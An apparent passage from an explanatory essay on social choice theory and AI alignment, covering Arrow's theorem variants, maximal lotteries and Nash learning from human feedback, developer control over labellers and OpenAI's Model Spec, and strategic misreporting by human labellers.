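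Arrow first defended the ordering requirement by saying that collective preferences should "reflect rational choice-making". The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this treats a group as if it were a person. Arrow then argued that choices should not depend on the path taken to reach them, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that this requires less than a full ordering. Only strict preference must be transitive, so a group could rank B above C and still treat A as tied with both.

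### Why a slightly weaker requirement gains little

Sen found in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with the rest of Arrow's conditions, but the rule he used to prove it was unattractive. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) explains why, with a result Gibbard had reached in 1969. If strict preference must be transitive but ties need not be, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is a *liberum veto oligarchy*, in which one group gets its way whenever all its members agree, and any member can block a collective preference that goes against their own.

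Arrow's proof repeatedly splits a decisive group until one person is left, but the splitting can stop earlier if the collective preference need not be a full ordering. Suppose the smallest decisive group has several members, including Ann. Ann ranks the answers A, B, C, the other members rank them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. The group agrees on B over C, so the collective preference puts B above C. If it put A above C, Ann would have prevailed alone. If it put C above A, it would also put B above A, and the other members would have prevailed without her. Either result would create a smaller decisive group, so A and C must tie, even though only Ann prefers A to C. A full ordering rules out this tie because B is above C, so B would also have to be above A, and the other members would again prevail without Ann.

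If the developer wants to treat people alike, the oligarchy has to include everybody. Any disagreement about two answers then produces a tie. All three answers tie for the 23 people in the earlier example, and with a billion users almost every pair of answers would tie.

A still weaker requirement is *acyclicity*, which forbids only cycles of strict preference. It allows A to rank above B and B above C while A and C tie. With a finite number of answers, acyclicity guarantees that at least one has nothing ranked above it. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) describes a 1977 result by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about acyclic rules that satisfy independence, neutrality (the rule treats every pair of answers alike) and monotonicity (extra support never hurts an answer). Under such a rule, however the people are divided into groups, at least one group has a veto as long as there are no more groups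 than answers. If all members of that group prefer x to y, the rule cannot rank y above x.

Suppose three groups of people rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Only one group opposes ranking A over B, only one opposes B over C, and only one opposes C over A. If no single group could block a collective preference, the collective would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. With more answers, the same construction works for more and smaller groups.

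With 23 people and three answers, we can make the groups no larger than eight. If the rule also treats people alike, any eight people must have a veto, so one answer can rank above another only if at least 16 people prefer it (assuming nobody is indifferent). The largest majority in the example, 15 to 8 for C over A, is too small. With nine answers the requirement rises to 21 people, and with 23 or more answers everyone has a veto. Under such a rule, every labeller of a language model would have a veto, because the model has far more possible answers than any developer has labellers.

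*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) avoids these vetoes by also weakening independence. Its rule, Split Cycle, discards the smallest majority in each cycle, which leaves B unbeaten among the 23. But a developer willing to weaken independence can already get a full ranking, for instance from ranked pairs.

### Letting the model answer at random

If the collective preference may contain cycles, the developer needs another way to choose from A, B and C. The developer could, for example, choose the probability with which the model gives each answer instead of looking for a single best one.

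Suppose two players each secretly pick an answer. Each player scores the number of people who prefer their answer to the opponent's, minus the number who prefer the opponent's. This is a *zero-sum game*, because one player gains whatever the other loses. Any predictable choice can be beaten, because C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a player can pick answers at random, with certain probabilities, and never lose on average, whatever the opponent does. These probabilities are the maximal lottery.

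For the 23 people, the scores are as follows.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| C | +7 | −3 | 0 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers. The lottery has to score at least zero against each of them. Its average score against itself is exactly zero, so if it uses all three answers, it can't score above zero against any of them. That gives

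$$7c - b = 0, \qquad a - 3c = 0, \qquad 3b - 7a = 0.$$

So b is 7c and a is 3c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the model should give A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11.

We can check this with eleven replies, of which three are A, seven are B and one is C. A rival that always gives C beats the three As by 7 votes each and loses to the seven Bs by 3 votes each, for a total of zero. A rival that always gives A gains 7 votes in total against the Bs and loses 7 against the C, which is also zero. A rival that always gives B loses 3 votes in total against the As and gains 3 against the C, which is zero again. A rival that mixes its answers gets an average of these results, so its expected total is zero too.

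C, the Borda winner, appears only 9% of the time. Each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B is common because C beats A by a large margin, so if B were rare, a rival that gave C would win easily.

Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique except in degenerate cases with ties, and that if one answer beats all the others by majority vote, the lottery always gives that answer.

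### Training a model to play the game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train language models on this principle. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The preference model doesn't have to score each answer separately, so it can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for the language model with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy.

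A win rate is a majority margin on a different scale (15 votes to 8 is a win rate of 65%), so both approaches have the same solution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves this, even when some people are indifferent between answers. The proof assumes that indifferent people pick each answer equally often, which is more plausible if the developer randomises the order in which answers appear. The result also requires a finite set of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

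Another advantage of a preference model is that the chance that people prefer A to B, unlike a reward, does not change with the mix of opponents. With limited data, the mix still affects how accurate the predictions are. However, Munos and colleagues point out that a developer can keep adding to a preference model as training continues, whereas a reward model needs refitting.

A model that always trains to beat its latest version can go round the cycle indefinitely without reaching the equilibrium. Averaging over all past versions would solve this, but storing them takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues instead train the model against a blend of its current version and the starting model. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the latest version converges to an equilibrium, though one that includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

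Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Their best version won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary RLHF. A version that played only against itself won 48.9%, and one that trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. The method therefore works on a real task, and its results depend heavily on the choice of opponent. As Munos and colleagues say, the figures don't show that the method is better than RLHF, because the comparison also depends on how good the preference model and the reward model were.

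The experiments in *Jackpot!* test the social choice properties more directly by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons and prompting it for a favourite colour. In one population, 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. After ordinary RLHF, the model almost always output red, the Borda winner, while after training with a method from the Nash learning family it output blue, which most people ranked first. In another population, the majorities formed a balanced cycle. The model trained with the Nash method output each colour about a third of the time, and the one trained with RLHF always output green. The preferences didn't favour green, so that choice resulted from chance in the training.

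This test uses one prompt with three possible answers. It checks whether the algorithms behave as the theory predicts, but gives little evidence of how often the two methods would differ on real prompts.

### Why this lottery and not another

Giving up the ranking doesn't determine which probabilities a developer should use. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps cyclic preferences, but builds on repeatedly replacing an answer with one that people tend to prefer. In a simple version, the model starts with one answer, picks one of the other two at random, and switches to it with probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. For the 23 people, the model would spend 28% of its time on A, 36% on B and 37% on C, making C the most common answer instead of the rarest.

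*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives a principled reason to use the maximal lottery. It applies Arrow's conditions to probability mixes of alternatives instead of the alternatives alone. People may rank the alternatives themselves in any way. Individual and group preferences over mixes must be continuous (tiny changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference) and convex (roughly, if two mixes are both better than a third, so is any blend of the two). They must also meet a technical symmetry condition, but they need not be transitive.

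With at least five alternatives, exactly one rule that treats people alike then satisfies both the Pareto condition and independence. Under this rule, if one answer is drawn from each of two mixes, the better mix is the one more likely to supply the answer that a randomly picked person prefers. The mixes that no other mix beats are the maximal lotteries.

The collective preference still contains the cycle among A, B and C, but the cycle no longer prevents a best choice, because continuity and convexity guarantee that some lottery over the answers has nothing ranked above it. The choices are also consistent in that the lottery stays the same if the developer removes an answer it never uses. Borda count fails this test because removing A, which it ranks last, changes its choice from C to B.

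### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on a strong assumption about how people choose between lotteries. Brandl and Brandt prove that with four or more alternatives, independence, the Pareto condition and equal treatment are compatible only if each person prefers whichever lottery over the alternatives is more likely to give them the better result. Someone who ranks the answers A, B, C must then prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain. This holds even if C would be a disaster and A is barely better than B.

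Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people chose the option more likely to give them the better outcome. But people who insure their houses do the opposite, since they would most likely be better off not paying the premium. The assumption that people choose this way also allows a single person's preferences to run in a circle. Suppose someone ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst. They prefer C for certain to a mix of 40% A and 60% D, because C is better 60% of the time. They prefer that mix to one of 60% B and 40% D, because the first mix gives the better answer 40% of the time and the second does so 36% of the time. And they prefer the mix of 60% B and 40% D to C for certain, because it gives a better answer than C 60% of the time.

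Harsanyi's premises exclude such preferences, because they require people to maximise expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that if everybody does so and the developer wants equal treatment, Arrow's impossibility returns unless each person merely sorts the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable. *Jackpot!* describes maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that escapes Arrow's theorem, but this holds only under these assumptions about people's attitudes to chance.

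Independence here requires only that the collective preference over mixes of A and B stay the same if nobody changes their preferences over those mixes. A stronger version, covering any two mixes on their own, would make the conditions inconsistent again. The probabilities in the chosen lottery can still depend on a third answer. With only A and B available, the 23 people's lottery always gives A, but adding C cuts A's probability to 27%. The added option made no difference in the colour experiment because blue beat both of the others.

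The probabilities can move in the wrong direction. Suppose two of the four people who rank the answers C, A, B switch to A, C, B. C's majority over A shrinks from 15–8 to 13–10, and nothing else changes. The lottery is now 3/7 A, 3/7 B and 1/7 C, so C's probability rises from 9% to 14% after it loses support. A developer would find this hard to explain to the two people who moved C down. It happens because C now beats A by less, so the lottery needs a smaller chance of B to avoid losing to an alternative that always gives C.

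Accepting cycles also creates a practical problem. A company that ships a new model whenever a majority prefers it to the old one could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, paying for each upgrade and ending up with the model it started with. Philosophers use a similar example, the *money pump*, to argue that intransitive preferences are irrational. Brandl and Brandt reply that the money pump depends on offering the options in pairs. Someone who can choose from all the mixes at once picks the best one and has no reason to trade it. This is a fair answer for a developer choosing what to train, but head-to-head wins over the previous model would no longer show that the models were getting better overall.

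### Unpredictable answers

Under a lottery, two people who ask the same contested question may get different answers, and someone who dislikes an answer can ask again until they get one they prefer. That may be tolerable for a poem, but it is hard to accept when the lottery determines whether the model helps with a risky request.

The lottery mixes answers only when no single answer beats or ties with every other by majority vote. In a balanced cycle, always giving the same answer is predictable but just as arbitrary, as the colour experiment showed. A developer could also draw from the lottery once for each contested question and keep the result. Every answer would have had a chance and users would get consistent replies, but people whose preferred answer wasn't drawn would lose out every time the question came up.

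Sometimes the mix needn't involve chance. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates disagree about four budget proposals. The lottery puts one-sixth on each of two proposals and two-thirds on a third, and the delegates can blend the budgets in those proportions. A developer could divide computing time between projects in the same way. Blending in proportion to the lottery treats each unit of a resource as equally valuable, which ignores diminishing returns.

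Nash learning's random answers don't represent minorities in proportion to their numbers. With only two answers, the minority's choice never appears, which is Cai and Zheng's objection to the method. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match people's first choices. C is the favourite of 26% of the 23 people but appears 9% of the time. A developer who wants the model's answers to reflect how many people hold each view needs a different objective, such as the distributional conditions that Xiao and colleagues propose.

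### Strength of preference and the starting model

Like majority voting, the maximal lottery ignores how much people care. Gölz and colleagues showed that no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average utility when the developer has only comparisons, which partly answers this objection. But their result does not help a developer who has good evidence about what is at stake for each person. The developer also cannot add that evidence and keep Brandl and Brandt's theorem, because its conditions rule out any role for how strongly an individual prefers one alternative to another.

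The penalty for leaving the starting model causes a different problem. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the penalty always has exactly one equilibrium, which is mathematically useful, but that equilibrium isn't the maximal lottery. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept economists developed for players who choose better options more often but not always. The model keeps giving some answers that a majority rejects, so variety in its answers is no longer a sign that people's preferences form a cycle.

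The penalty can even reverse a clear majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, but the starting model gives Y 90% of the time. If τ sets the strength of the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\frac{\Pr(X)}{\Pr(Y)} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.1/\tau}.$$

The trained model still gives Y 77% of the time when τ is 0.1, but it almost always gives X when τ is 0.01. The maximal lottery would give only X, regardless of the starting model.

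In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that a learning method without the penalty converges to an equilibrium of the original game, even if the game has several. Answers that start out extremely rare can become common quickly because their probability grows exponentially.

That removes the mathematical need for a penalty, but the penalty still has a practical use. Munos and colleagues include it partly because the preference model may be accurate only for answers like those the starting model gives, and training can push the language model towards other answers that the preference model wrongly favours. A developer who weakens the penalty to follow the majority more closely therefore needs comparisons that also cover answers the starting model rarely gives but the trained model might.

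## Whether non-dictatorship guards against concentrated control

Non-dictatorship is easy to accept, since nobody in this debate wants one labeller to decide everything, but it is a very weak condition. A rule violates it only if one person's strict preferences prevail in every possible profile, so a rule can satisfy it even when one person's preferences prevail in almost every profile.

Suppose Ann has 49 votes and 51 other people have one each. If all 51 oppose her, she loses by 51 to 49, so she isn't a dictator. But if one of them joins her they tie, and if two join her she wins. If the others voted by tossing coins, she would lose about one in two quadrillion elections. Three more votes would make her a dictator but would hardly ever change a result.

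Borda count, which standard RLHF approximates, allows even more lopsided weights. Suppose there are ten answers, Ann has 89% of the total weight, and she ranks A directly above B. If everyone else ranks B first and A last, their nine-place preference counts for 9 × 0.11 = 0.99 and her one-place preference counts for 0.89, so B finishes above A. With m answers, Ann is a dictator only if her share exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is 99.9% for a thousand answers. One labeller could therefore supply nearly all the data without violating non-dictatorship.

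Mishra makes a similar complaint in a footnote. If two labellers held all the power between them, there would be no dictator, but few people would call the process democratic. Mishra concludes that a democratic procedure has to give every labeller the same weight.

### Equal weights

Anonymity rules out Ann's 49 votes, because swapping her ballot with someone else's could change the result. Conitzer and colleagues question whether this democratic norm should apply to AI training. Some evaluators have more experience, and some are influenced by others.

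Both reasons are sound when a question has a correct answer. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, other people are right 60% of the time, and everyone judges independently. The odds that the expert is right are 9 to 1, and the odds for each of the others are 1.5 to 1. If five of the others disagree with the expert, their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the expert is still more likely to be right until a sixth person joins them. Independence matters because five people who repeat the same article provide roughly one opinion, so three people who checked the facts separately may be better evidence.

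A developer can sometimes measure accuracy instead of assuming it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right. Road sensors later show the answer, and the app adjusts each driver's weight based on their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by reporting honestly, but they note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. Nor can a sensor settle whether a model should help with a morally contested request.

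The argument from correlated opinions also fails for questions of value. If a million people hold the same view because they grew up in the same religion, their opinions are highly correlated, but each of them still has to live with the result. Counting their opinions as one would take away almost all their influence.

But weighting labellers equally doesn't guarantee that users are treated equally. Suppose women are half of a model's users but only 25 of its 100 labellers. Counting each woman's ballot twice and each man's as two-thirds of a vote gives both groups 50 votes. This violates anonymity, but it represents the users better. Anonymity also doesn't prevent one person from labelling a thousand pairs while another labels ten, or prevent someone from taking part through several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues mention a separate condition, *false-name-proofness*, under which nobody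 can gain by using extra accounts.

### Control from outside the vote

Non-dictatorship doesn't restrict a developer who overrules all the labellers, because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters and the developer is not. A rule that makes a model refuse a request whatever the labellers prefer instead violates *non-imposition*, which requires that, for any two answers, people's preferences could put either one above the other. The Pareto condition implies non-imposition, because people can put one answer above another by unanimously preferring it.

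Without independence, Arrow's conditions therefore do little more than prevent a developer from overriding a unanimous preference. Suppose the developer writes down their own ranking of the answers and builds the collective ranking from the top. For each place, they pick the answer they like best among those left, skipping any that everyone ranks below another remaining answer. This rule works for every profile, always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, treats all labellers alike and has no dictator. It violates only independence, which ordinary RLHF violates too. Yet the 23 people in the earlier example don't all agree about any pair of answers, so the collective ranking is simply the developer's own.

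A requirement to treat all answers alike would exclude this rule. Maskin and Young both impose that requirement, but Arrow doesn't. Developers deliberately violate it when they set safety limits. A developer can defend a ban on instructions for spreading a pathogen by pointing to the people it protects, most of whom never label anything. That is a good reason, but it doesn't come from counting preferences, so the developer must justify each such exception separately.

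### Choices the developer makes before the vote

Developers can also shape the result without overruling anyone, through choices such as these:

- Who labels. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour there was cheap, and that OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers.
- What instructions they get. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers different priorities for training and for evaluation.
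- Which prompts they see. Labels reveal nothing directly about subjects that no prompt raises, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how someone can favour a model by choosing prompts in its best language.
- Which rules stay fixed. These include the method for combining labels and any limits that labels cannot change.

Selecting labellers can reverse a majority even if every label counts equally. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants prefer blunt answers, 400 prefer cautious ones, and the researchers prefer caution. If a screening test passes 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, the developer hires 120 people who prefer blunt answers and 240 who prefer cautious ones. Two-thirds of the labellers then prefer caution, compared with 40% of the applicants.

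A developer can also make C, B or A win by choosing between Borda count, ranked pairs and instant runoff after seeing the 23 rankings. All three rules treat people equally, so requiring equal treatment doesn't prevent this. The developer needs to commit to one rule before collecting the labels.

Developers could give up some of this control. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing evaluators the way organisers choose representative citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They also mention letting people delegate their feedback to someone they trust. Each method would limit the developer's power to pick evaluators, but not its power over prompts and instructions.

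### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a democratic reason for publishing it, that control of AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few", but the Model Spec itself gives the company the final say.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes who directs the model under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, application developers direct the model within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the document is still the only source of instructions at the highest level. Users can explicitly override principles at the user level.

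The revision gives users more say over style. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because it thinks answers should adapt to each person's language, culture and preferences. Choices like these don't require a collective ranking. But the company still sets the defaults for people who haven't expressed a preference. Publishing the defaults lets outsiders criticise them, which would be hard if they were visible only in a reward model.

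### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examines whether the public agrees with the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

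The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants weren't asked to read the Spec, so this doesn't mean that people endorse 80% of it. The model may have agreed with participants partly because it had been trained on data about human preferences.

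Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says it is less likely to adopt changes at the higher levels of the Spec, especially those that apply to the whole platform. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise was a consultation, in which OpenAI could have refused a change even if all 1,000 participants had wanted it.

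OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping that discretion. Participants judged answers one at a time, without considering what might happen if the model gave the same answer to millions of people. Someone might like a persuasive political message but object to a system that sends tailored versions to a whole electorate. A developer could ask people about these wider consequences too, instead of judging them on people's behalf.

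The study led to changes in the document, but its effect on the models is harder to judge. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that current models don't fully reflect the October 2026 version.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same group of participants to study why people prefer some answers over others. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers published the full set and a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

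The method for scoring answers with the full set of criteria multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one person writes a criterion and gives it a 10, it adds 10 points to an answer that meets it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average also adds 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Adding up the ratings instead would give the second criterion 80 points. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of combining the ratings lead to different scores.

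The shorter set removes conflicts but also drops some minority opinions. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full set includes requests for both a balanced discussion and a clear, one-sided stance, while the shorter set keeps only the request for balance. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter set often reflects the group's dominant perspectives.

In a follow-up study with 140 of the prompts, the two versions ordered about 90% of pairs of answers the same way. But every answer to a given prompt was either the crowd's earlier favourite or a rewrite of it, so the study provides little evidence about answers that only a minority would choose.

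A developer can also ask people to choose the principles directly. Conitzer and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI as an example of principles that come from an earlier collective choice. This moves the disagreement to a different stage. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict.

### Labellers who misreport

Giving people real influence also gives them a reason to misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner for every profile, and at least three answers can win, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking or the rule is a dictatorship. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes this result as building on Arrow's theorem.

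A rule that never rewards misreporting is called *strategyproof*. Pooled RLHF isn't strategyproof, because it approximates Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for people with different values can also reward misreporting. The paper's example has two labellers and two answers. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, and the developer estimates what each values and adds up the results.

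| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail, which is Ann's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth, which is Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, A wins. If Ann labels as though warmth were as bad as detail is good, B wins, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the value the group could have obtained, no matter how many others are honest.

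Completely removing the incentive to misreport can also make the result much worse. With k labellers, the best result can be k times as good as what any strategyproof method achieves. Suppose each of ten labellers values a different favourite answer at 1, a shared compromise at 0.99 and everything else at 0. The compromise has an average value of 0.99, but a dictator would choose their own favourite, which has an average value of only 0.1. A majority vote between two fixed answers is also strategyproof, but it doesn't help if both answers are bad.

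Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. As with ratings, someone already below the median can't move it by reporting an even lower number. The most anyone can gain by misreporting roughly halves each time the number of pairs labellers judge quadruples.

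The guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That isn't true of Ann and Ben's answers, because adding detail means losing warmth. The method also works well only when the median is close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, the median gain from mentioning the grant is −1 but the average is 1.2, and adding more labellers wouldn't close that gap.

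*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* identifies two methods that are fully strategyproof when the model chooses between two answers to each prompt. One is a separate majority vote on every prompt. The other is *random dictatorship*, which picks a labeller at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under random dictatorship, because a labeller's report matters only if that labeller is picked. But for the ten labellers with a shared compromise, it would choose one person's favourite instead of the compromise and produce an average value of 0.1.

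A developer doesn't have to put one person in charge, because the paper proves that a single model can vary its answers to give everyone the same expected benefit as the random draw. The word "dictator" is also a poor guide to equality. Random dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of deciding, whereas Ann's 49 votes let her win almost every time without making her a dictator.

Keeping the voting rule secret might make manipulation harder. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to misreport when they don't know the rule or how others will vote, but they compare relying on this to security through obscurity in computing. Secrecy would also hide the developer's influence, which is usually much greater than any one labeller's. An and Du suggest designing incentives, sampling and the aggregation rule together to resist manipulation. A developer who does this can publish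 the rule so that outsiders can check how it combined the labellers' judgments, while keeping individual labels confidential to give labellers less information to exploit.
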